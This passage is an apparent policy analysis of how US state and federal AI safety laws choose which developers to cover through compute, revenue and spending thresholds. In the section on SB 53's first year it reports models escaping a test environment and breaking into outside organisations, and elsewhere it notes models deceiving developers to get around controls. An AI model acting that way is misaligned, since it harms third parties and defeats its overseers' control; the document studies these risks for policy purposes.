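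The other is a rule based on use. Newsom complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Those criteria make sense for software that screens job applicants or helps run a hospital, but they are less helpful for the harms in SB 1047. Somebody who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon can ask for it at home, using an ordinary consumer service. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, had answered this point at Wiener's town hall, saying that such attacks are already illegal and that the law does not stop terrorists from attempting them.

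In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi, who supported the bill, read Newsom's veto message as a preference for restricting how models are used over requiring developers to build them safely. That reading fits the message's passage on high-risk settings but not its passage on small models, which is about what a model can do, regardless of who uses it.

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers must adopt safety protocols, but the immediate effect of his veto was to leave the state without a testing duty for any model. If SB 1047 missed dangerous small models, the legislature could have kept its duties for large models and added duties for small ones. President Biden's executive order had already taken a similar approach to reporting, with a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data,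 such as DNA. The lower threshold would probably still have missed MegaSyn, but it shows that lawmakers can treat specialised models separately.

Only Newsom's claim about false security gives a reason to reject the duties for large models too. It assumes that a law covering only some dangerous models would make people so careless about the rest that having no law would be safer, and Newsom offered no evidence for this.

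### The sponsors' reply

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. His office repeated that the bill would have covered only systems that cost more than $100 million to train. Supporters of the veto also claimed to be protecting small developers. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) quoted Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, thanking Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" compete with big technology companies.

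Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece published the following month, gave the fullest defence of a narrow scope. It argued that without a threshold, every developer would have to pay for expensive evaluations, which many start-ups could not afford, and that most of the models would be harmless. Like Heim and Koessler, it proposed using compute only as a first filter.

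This is a good reply to anyone who wants every model tested, but it does not show that models below the threshold are safe. The article accepted that testing every model might catch some dangerous ones that a compute filter would miss, and that newer models such as OpenAI's o1 might weaken the link between training compute and capability. It suggested, among other remedies, covering models that perform as well as those above the compute threshold, as the Senate's version of the bill had done in May.

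That version would have met part of Newsom's objection, because it could have covered a smaller general-purpose model that performed as well as larger ones. It probably would not have covered a specialised tool like MegaSyn, which might do badly on general benchmarks. But it could also have imposed testing on an efficient start-up with a modest budget, the kind of company Wiener had promised to leave alone.

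After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how frontier models and their risks were developing. Senator Scott Wiener's office cited the group's work in 2025 when promoting his next bill, SB 53.

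## California, New York and Illinois: compute and company revenue

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, State Senator Wiener's second attempt at a law on advanced AI. The new law keeps the old bill's threshold of 10^26 operations used in training, drops the threshold for training cost and adds one for company revenue. It also requires much less of developers, mostly that they publish information. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

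### Who is a frontier developer in California

Counsel Stack's copy of the statute defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised tool such as MegaSyn would therefore be outside the law no matter how much compute its developer used.

A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started to train a frontier model. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

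The compute total includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 to improve the model's reasoning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is covered. The model would not be covered under Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training.

SB 53 appears to exempt companies that adapt somebody else's model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to pass the threshold. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model with 10^24 operations has itself used only that amount, even if the model was originally trained with 3 × 10^26. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning, and the EU has its one-third rule, but SB 53's definitions contain nothing similar.

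The revenue figure covers everything a company sells, including products that have nothing to do with AI. It also includes the revenue of any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. A large technology company therefore can't avoid the higher tier by putting its AI lab in a subsidiary with no sales. But if it holds a minority stake in a start-up without controlling it, its revenue doesn't count towards the start-up's total.

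### What each tier has to do

*SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, sets out the duties in each tier. The penalty in the last row comes from National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Duty or penalty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
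|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model by the time of release | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | No | Yes |
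| Say how far outside evaluators were involved | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Not listed | Yes |

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

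*California Enacts SB-53*, a legal summary from Mondaq, lists the basic facts that every frontier developer must publish, none of which concerns testing. They are the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

Suppose a start-up has raised $5 billion from investors, has annual sales of $300 million and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Money from investors isn't revenue, so the start-up is in the lower tier. It has to publish which languages the model supports, but it doesn't have to test the model or disclose what testing it did, including whether anyone checked if the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

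Large frontier developers must disclose their testing, but the law sets no standard for it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. The framework must cover, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, how it uses outside evaluators and how it reviews the results before release.

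The closest thing to a testing duty in the law is the requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test breaks the law. The state can enforce less against a company whose commitments are vaguer.

### How the revenue threshold got into the bill

SB 53 had no revenue threshold in early July 2025. According to the committee's July analysis, the bill's duties applied to any "large developer", meaning anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The committee then added a $100 million revenue threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". It also added annual outside audits to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

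By September, the threshold was $500 million and lawmakers had removed the audits. The committee said lawmakers had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The higher revenue threshold did not simply shrink the law, because the September version also created the lower tier. The effect on a developer that passes the compute threshold depends on its revenue:

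| Annual revenue | Early July text | After the July amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Full duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| More than $100 million, up to $500 million | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Basic duties |
| More than $500 million | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2030 | Full duties, without audits |

The final law cut duties most for the middle group of developers. A developer with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish its safety protocol and test results under either July version, but the final law requires neither. The smallest developers went from no duties back to a few.

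Another September change narrowed which models the largest companies must cover. The July version required a company that had trained one model above the compute threshold to write a protocol for all its foundation models and explain why it left any out. The final law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a large developer does not have to include a very capable model trained with 6 × 10^25.

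Lawmakers also dropped a provision in the July text that would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation every year, taking account of how early a company could know that it was covered, how simple the definition was and whether outsiders could check it. The final law instead requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the thresholds each year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can make them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's compute threshold itself unless the Parliament or the member states object.

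Even the July version would not have let the Attorney General bring small companies under the law. If he found that "less well-resourced developers" might create substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal promptly and wait for a new law. The final act keeps part of this idea in its findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They state that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may be needed then. So lawmakers knew about the gap and left it for later, but they did not require smaller developers to produce the test results that would show when new legislation was needed.

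### What Newsom's experts had advised

The experts Newsom appointed after his SB 1047 veto published their final advice in June 2025, three months before he signed SB 53. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats thresholds as necessary but imperfect, since risk varies continuously and a threshold splits developers into two groups. It recommends that lawmakers start from their goals. If they want to encourage start-ups, they can exempt companies with little revenue or few staff. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous capabilities, they should sort models by their results on tests for those capabilities.

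The report calls generic developer-level thresholds, such as company size, "generally undesirable" in the current AI industry, for two reasons. First, small organisations can build influential and risky models. The report cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example and adds that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as the number of employees. Second, a size threshold could cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because a company's total size doesn't indicate anything about its AI work.

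SB 53 deals with the second problem. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties unless it also trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and very few companies do that as an experiment. The first problem remains, since a revenue threshold leaves out a small company with a risky model.

The experts also advised against using compute alone, for five reasons:

- different kinds of model, such as text and video models, need very different amounts of compute;
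- better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, so a threshold may need frequent updates;
- compute does not reflect how widely people use a model or how the developer distributes it, which limits how well it predicts risk;
- developers increasingly spend compute when a model answers a question, and training compute doesn't include that;
- distillation and artificially generated training data make the total hard to calculate.

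Like Heim and Koessler, the report suggests using compute, if at all, only as a first filter.

SB 53 nominally follows this advice because it uses compute together with revenue. But most of the five reasons concern risky models that a compute threshold misses, and adding a second condition doesn't cover them. A dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall outside SB 53 even without the revenue threshold. The law would need a separate way to cover such a model, like the Commission's power to designate models under the EU AI Act.

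The Institute for Law &amp; AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on an earlier draft, was more favourable to numerical thresholds but agreed that they could become obsolete and would need updating. The experts' final version said that officials should be able to replace the measure as well as the number, but SB 53 gives no official that power.

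### The case for a revenue threshold

To comply, a company has to hire specialists, design tests, pay outside evaluators and write up the results, and most of this costs about the same whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose the full programme costs $3 million a year. That is 0.6% of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales and 30% for one with $10 million. A law that imposes the same programme on both puts the smaller company at a disadvantage to the bigger one, which may be its main competitor.

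Other fields of law also adjust duties to an organization's size. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions that US workplace-safety rules excuse firms with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury records, and that banks with at least $250 billion in assets face extra scrutiny because their failure could damage the whole financial system.

Few people understand both the biology and the model well enough to test whether a model can help with biological weapons. A start-up that can't hire such people may produce a poor evaluation, which could be worse than none if people rely on it.

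Auditors can also confirm a company's revenue. This matters because, the experts warn, a law may fail if each company alone decides whether it is covered. They say this problem arose with an earlier AI policy in New York.

Some supporters see the narrow scope as the law's main strength. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, praises the combined thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue for keeping the law clear and limited to a few companies.

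However, the compute threshold already excludes almost every small firm, which weakens the argument about fixed costs. On the earlier estimates, a 10^26-operation training run costs $70 million to $139 million. A company that can afford that can usually afford a $3 million testing programme, which would add about 2% to 4% to the bill. Adding a revenue threshold mostly helps companies with a lot of money and few sales, rather than struggling start-ups.

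This could change as computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computation every 2.1 years, a run that cost $70 million in 2024 would cost about $18 million by late 2028, and the same testing programme would add 17% to that. By then a revenue threshold might protect firms that really are small, but many more of them would also be able to build models of that size.

### Revenue measures sales

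The main objection to a revenue threshold is that low revenue doesn't make a developer's model less dangerous. Someone planning a biological attack needs access to only one capable model, and it would help them just as much if its developer earned little.

A company with high revenue usually has many users, so a fault in its model can affect more people. Revenue is therefore a reasonable basis for rules about misinformation or unreliable medical advice, where the damage grows with the number of users. But a single user or a single escaped model could cause the harms SB 53 covers, so revenue is a poor basis for rules about them.

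Revenue is especially misleading in three situations. A developer that gives its model away may have tens of millions of users and little income. A developer that uses its model only for its own research may have no income, yet SB 53 requires only large developers to provide summaries of the risks from internal use. And a fast-growing company will be in the wrong tier for a while, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up with $300 million in sales in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 stays in the lower tier until the end of 2027, even if it releases the world's most capable model in the summer of 2027.

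A lawmaker who accepts both the cost argument and this objection could require every developer above the compute threshold to test, but use company size to decide how much paperwork each one owes. The EU does roughly this. Alternatively, the law could measure a company's spending instead of its revenue, which would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales.

### New York started with spending and moved to revenue

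New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53. The bill measured spending, and its definitions were more ambitious than California's in one respect.

The June text, like SB 1047, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from such a model if the developer spent more than $5 million on compute. This clause addressed the weakness that distillation creates for compute thresholds. At Heim and Koessler's price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a fourteenth of the 10^26 threshold.

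But the duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have had a frontier model but no duties. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered the smaller models that big developers make from their own larger ones. That would still have been useful, because those models often have many users, but small developers would have remained exempt.

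The June text was also closer to a testing duty. It required large developers to have a written protocol with testing procedures and to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. It also prohibited them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, which passed them in 2026. The amended law follows California's closely. It keeps the 10^26 threshold for frontier models but drops the cost test, and it replaces the $100 million threshold for compute spending with one of $500 million in annual revenue. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

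Switching from spending to revenue changes which companies have the full duties. A start-up that has spent $400 million on training and sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the June text, but it is below the revenue threshold in the final law. A company with $600 million in sales that spends $80 million on its first 10^26-operation model has the full duties only under the final law. The start-up seems the more likely of the two to be working on the most advanced models.

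The June text also exempted accredited colleges and universities for their academic research. This made little difference under a spending threshold, because hardly any university can spend $100 million on training models. It matters more under a revenue threshold, because a university with a teaching hospital can easily take in more than $500 million a year without selling any AI. If such a university trained a large enough model, it would count as a large developer unless the law exempted it. California's definitions have no such exemption.

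### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315 also combines compute with company revenue, and it requires independent audits from 2028. In July 2025, California's lawmakers proposed requiring audits from 2030 but later dropped the requirement.

Under a disclosure duty alone, the public has to take the developer's word for what it did. An audit addresses this weakness, but its value depends on the auditor's independence. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. An auditor also needs a standard to judge a company's conduct against. If that standard is the company's own framework, a developer that made modest promises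 can pass easily.

Audits make the duties stricter for developers the law already covers, but they don't help with a capable model whose developer is below the revenue threshold.

The three laws are similar enough that *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. It also mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Because of this similarity, companies can write one framework for several states, and a developer with $400 million in revenue is exempt from the main duties in both California and New York.

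### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He said the audits might return under California's next governor.

Events that summer tested the incident-reporting duty first. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that an OpenAI model escaped a controlled test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It also reports that Anthropic's Claude models broke into three outside organisations. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for such behaviour during training and evaluation.

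These incidents exposed a weakness in the law. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high threshold for what developers must report. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm is catastrophic, which can mean more than $1 billion of damage with nobody hurt. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, and the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk. Under the July 2025 draft, a loss of control that caused any financial damage would have counted, so a break-in that cost its victim money might have been reportable.

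The incidents provide much less evidence about the revenue threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are both large frontier developers, so the law already covered them, and the problem was how little it required. The lack of similar reports from smaller developers doesn't show that their models are safe, because SB 53 doesn't require those developers to publish risk assessments, and the same narrow definition limits which incidents they have to report.

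Outside assessments of California's SB 53 were fairly positive. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 report by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later laws. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks what they say. The report lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's risk management for years.

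If the purpose of SB 53 is to gather evidence, the revenue threshold limits what California can learn. The state learns a good deal about testing at companies with more than $500 million in revenue and almost nothing about testing at the others. When it decides whether smaller developers need stricter rules, it will have the least evidence about them.

The models and abilities that the compute threshold covers may also be changing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that only a few models were thought to exceed 10^26 operations, but that other major developers would probably pass that point soon. Reason Foundation, which supports the law, warns that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations when Newsom signed the law would take 5 × 10^25 by January 2027 and 2.5 × 10^25 by May 2028.

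The Department of Technology's first recommendations on the definitions are also due by January 2027. Newsom has meanwhile moved towards stricter duties. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to propose changes to the law, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. It recommends mandatory safety standards, independent testing, wider incident reporting and emergency powers to shut down dangerous models. The recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

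Independent testing throughout training and release would be a true testing duty, much heavier than anything in SB 53, so it matters more which companies it covers. Published accounts of the proposal differ on this. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes baseline standards for "all AI companies", while UA.News describes standards for major developers of advanced models. Neither mentions a change to the compute or revenue thresholds.

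Taken literally, the first version would require continuous outside testing of thousands of companies whose models could not cause a catastrophe. If "major" keeps its SB 53 meaning of more than $500 million in revenue, the second version would exempt the well-funded start-up with a 2 × 10^26-operation model and $300 million in sales from testing. Legislators can introduce bills to settle the matter when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

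## Research spending as the trigger: the entity-based proposal and the 2026 federal bills

A law that counts a developer's spending instead of its sales can cover a start-up that has billions from investors and nothing to sell. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued for such a trigger in July 2025, two months before California chose a revenue trigger. A year later, members of the US House of Representatives included a version of their proposal in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, alongside a compute threshold and a low revenue threshold. Anthropic has since circulated a rival draft with a compute threshold one-tenth as high, and David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, says the draft would catch start-ups.

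### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to apply to any company that spends heavily on developing advanced AI, whatever models it builds. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on research and development of broadly capable AI, or who plans to spend that much in the current year. Because plans count, the law could apply to a newly funded company before it had trained anything. They stress that the wording is illustrative. A legislature could pick another figure, count only spending on computing, or combine two spending tests.

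Proponents of the entity-based proposal accept that spending, like compute, is a proxy, but they think it will stay useful longer. By their count, five to ten US companies build the most advanced systems, and those companies' budgets change more slowly than their training methods. Legislators who aren't AI specialists can understand a budget. A high spending threshold also exempts small companies and lets a regulator with few technical staff focus on the developers that matter most.

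A law based on models also has to define what counts as a new model, which is awkward when developers constantly fine-tune and combine the ones they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having each company report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found in its systems. Between reports, the company would disclose any major decision likely to make its systems much more capable or more dangerous.

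Ball and Ramakrishnan's main precedent is banking. US regulators supervise many financial companies as a whole, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. They approve drugs one at a time, because a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is closer to banking, since developers keep changing their systems and attackers keep finding ways around the safeguards. The comparison works less well for open-weight models, because developers can't control downloaded copies.

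A company could try to dodge a spending threshold by dividing its research budget among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, such as the common-control tests in banking law. They also expect such attempts to be easy to spot, because so few companies can plausibly claim to be building the most advanced AI.

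### Risks that no single model reveals

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more original argument is that some dangers don't belong to any one model, so testing models one by one would miss them. They give several examples:

- A developer fails to protect a powerful training method, and a foreign government steals it to build models of its own.
- A company vets its staff badly, and an employee sabotages the systems it relies on for safety.
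- A developer runs dozens or hundreds of small models together as one system. Each used little training compute, but the system may be as dangerous as a single large model.
- A company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, and the risk depends partly on the other software and staff involved.
- One model is a highly capable autonomous agent but knows nothing secret about biological weapons, while a weaker model from the same company has that knowledge. Together they could do something neither could do alone.

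They also worry that a developer could use a model with hidden bad aims to train its next models or to watch for intruders, which would spread the damage well beyond the first model.

These are good reasons to impose duties on the whole company, but weaker reasons to use spending as the trigger. A law could apply to any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and require it to vet its staff, protect its research secrets and test its systems in combination. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this design a sensible intermediate step. It would miss a company that built a dangerous system entirely from small models, and in that case a spending trigger has an advantage. In the other examples, the law's requirements matter more than what triggers them.

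The paper does not specify what the duties should be. It describes a range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face, and its two authors say they may disagree about where on that range the law should be. Developers that meet a spending trigger could therefore face a testing duty or only a disclosure duty.

### Capable models from low spenders

Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves raise the main objection to their proposal. Dangerous abilities may spread until models well behind the most advanced ones can help many people make biological weapons. A law aimed at the biggest spenders would not reach the developers of those less advanced models.

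They answer that the law would still be necessary, even if it were no longer enough, because the most advanced systems would pose risks of their own, such as skilled deception during training, that somebody would have to study. This is a fair reason to keep duties on large companies, but it doesn't help with the smaller ones. On how to regulate risky systems behind the frontier, the paper says "we do not have any very good answer".

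They suggest that a second set of company-based rules might cover the smaller firms able to build such models if there were only a manageable number of them, but they doubt that the number would stay manageable for long. They also consider strict limits on possessing or using powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between countries. They are most confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attacks that use AI.

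Ball and Ramakrishnan say that a chief purpose of regulation, at least for now, is to help the public and officials find out how dangerous advanced AI is. But a trigger set at $1 billion a year produces evidence only about companies that spend at least that much. If a developer that spent less caught up, officials would not learn this from the law itself and would need some other way to know that a second set of rules was needed.

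### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. Four other members, drawn from both parties, joined them, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a blog post from that week.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Act then places the developer in one of three tiers based on financial criteria.

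| Tier | Gross revenue over the past 36 months | AI development spending over the past 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A company must pass both the spending test and the revenue test to move up a tier. The totals include its affiliates' money and cover three years, so the thresholds are lower than they look. A company that spends evenly reaches the large tier at about $333 million a year, a third of the figure in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording. The revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year.

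Because the three-year period rolls forward every month, a fast-growing company could become subject to new duties sooner under the bill than under SB 53, which uses a calendar-year test. The company's tier would change on the first day of the month after its totals passed both thresholds, but it would then have at least 90 days to meet most of the new duties.

The spending figure includes money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether or not the company's accounts treat it as an investment. Running finished models for customers isn't listed. A company may use the same chips for training at night and for customers during the day, and how much of their cost it should count is open to dispute. The total also includes safety testing, so a developer just below $1 billion could move up a tier by spending more on it.

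The bill's definition of an affiliate describes companies that control one another "through an intermediary" but doesn't mention direct control. Read literally, it might exclude a parent company that owns an AI lab directly, which would allow the evasion that Ball and Ramakrishnan thought the law could easily prevent. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could fix in a few words.

### What each tier would have to do

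Each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

| Duty | Frontier developer | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the time of release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Make no knowingly false statements in the model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
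| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an outside auditor every year to check that it followed the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send the Commerce Department summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register, name its main owners and pay a fee | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate | No | No | Yes |

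The basic tier has no testing duty. Its model reports must include any assessment of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework, but only large developers must have a framework. A smaller developer that has never written one could truthfully leave that part of the report empty.

The large tier comes much closer to a testing duty. The framework must apply to every frontier model the company has and explain how the company assesses whether each one has a dangerous capability. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Under SB 53, a developer can limit its legal exposure by promising little. Federal minimum requirements could prevent that, though the Under Secretary would decide how much testing to require.

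A large developer's auditor would check whether the company did what its framework promised. For very large developers only, a licensed outside organisation would check this and also judge whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, reporting at least every six months. The bill counts safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This would partly meet ARI's complaint that no current law requires safety practices to match the risks, but a company might still defend a sizeable risk by pointing to very large benefits.

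Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, however small, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, normally, later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

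The basic tier's incident reports are also more useful than California's. The bill counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. Break-ins like those by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 would probably qualify, even if the developer had no sales.

### Two hypothetical firms

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the financial tests. Each has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so both are frontier developers under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

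Firm A had $300 million in revenue last year and has spent $2 billion on AI development over the past three years. Its revenue is below the $500 million threshold for a large developer under SB 53, but it counts as one under the FRONTIER Act because it passes both the $50 million revenue test and the $1 billion spending test. The federal bill would require it to write and follow a framework and pay for an annual audit, none of which California requires of it.

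**Firm B** has no revenue and has spent $3 billion over the same period, half of it in the past year. It isn't a large developer under either law because it doesn't meet the revenue test in either. Yet it spends more than Firm A and, by that measure, is more likely to be building something new and dangerous.

If Firm B keeps its model for its own research, the federal government would learn very little about it. The model reports are due when a developer makes a model available to others, and only large developers must submit summaries of the risks from internal use. The Secretary of Commerce could still issue an emergency order against Firm B, but might have no test results to base it on unless the company had volunteered them or already had an incident.

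The revenue test is the bill's main departure from Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, which would cover Firm B on its spending alone. It is hard to see what the test achieves. It can't be meant to protect companies too poor to comply, since it only affects companies that have already spent $1 billion. Deleting it would bring in Firm B and leave Firm A's position unchanged.

The spending test leaves a different gap, because an efficient company can have fewer duties than a wasteful one that builds an equally capable model. On the earlier estimates, a training run of 10^26 operations costs between $70 million and $139 million. A developer that spent $139 million on the run and three times that amount on everything else, including staff and experiments, would have spent about $556 million in total. It would be in the basic tier even with strong sales.

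### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a longer discussion draft that the same two representatives published in June. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the June draft's definition of a large frontier developer largely matched the state laws, which set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The draft also counted a company as an ordinary frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, so Firm B would have had no duties under it.

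The July bill moved the $50 million revenue threshold from the bottom tier to the large tier, where it and a high spending threshold together replaced the previous, higher revenue threshold. This change made Firm A a large developer.

In the July bill, the sponsors extended the middle set of duties to more companies but confined the strictest duty to a few. The June draft required every large developer to retain a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safeguards were adequate. The July bill requires this only of the very large tier. A company with $2 billion in annual revenue and $2 billion in annual AI spending would have needed such an organisation under the June draft but not under the July bill, because its three-year spending of $6 billion is too low for that tier.

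### Who could move the thresholds

The Under Secretary could raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The bill requires a review at least every two years, and any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

This restriction makes the bill's own instructions harder to follow. The Under Secretary must aim for thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, taking account of better algorithms and cheaper hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the thresholds, because they let developers build equally capable models with less compute. If the Under Secretary concluded that models trained with 3 × 10^25 operations had become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold.

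State legislatures might want to cover such developers in the meantime, but the bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on AI developers for disclosing how they manage and test for catastrophic risk, having outsiders check them, or reporting safety incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at closely related state laws and names those of California, New York and Illinois.

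That clause counts anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as an AI developer, with no compute, revenue or spending threshold. A state therefore couldn't require a company outside all three federal tiers to publish its test results, even though no federal rule would require it either. On a literal reading, a state might still be able to make such a company test its own model, because the three areas don't mention a developer's private testing. But the state couldn't make the company disclose the results or have anyone check them.

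The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development in general, but only for three years. The July clause covers fewer subjects and has no end date. Replacing state laws with federal duties may be a good trade in the case of large developers, since the federal duties are stricter than California's in several ways, but it would leave the gap for smaller developers in place until Congress acted again.

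### Anthropic's draft and its compute threshold

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill, known as the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to the law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), any developer the bill covers would have to run tests for serious dangers, make its safety plans and reports public, and submit its models to regular review by registered outside evaluators.

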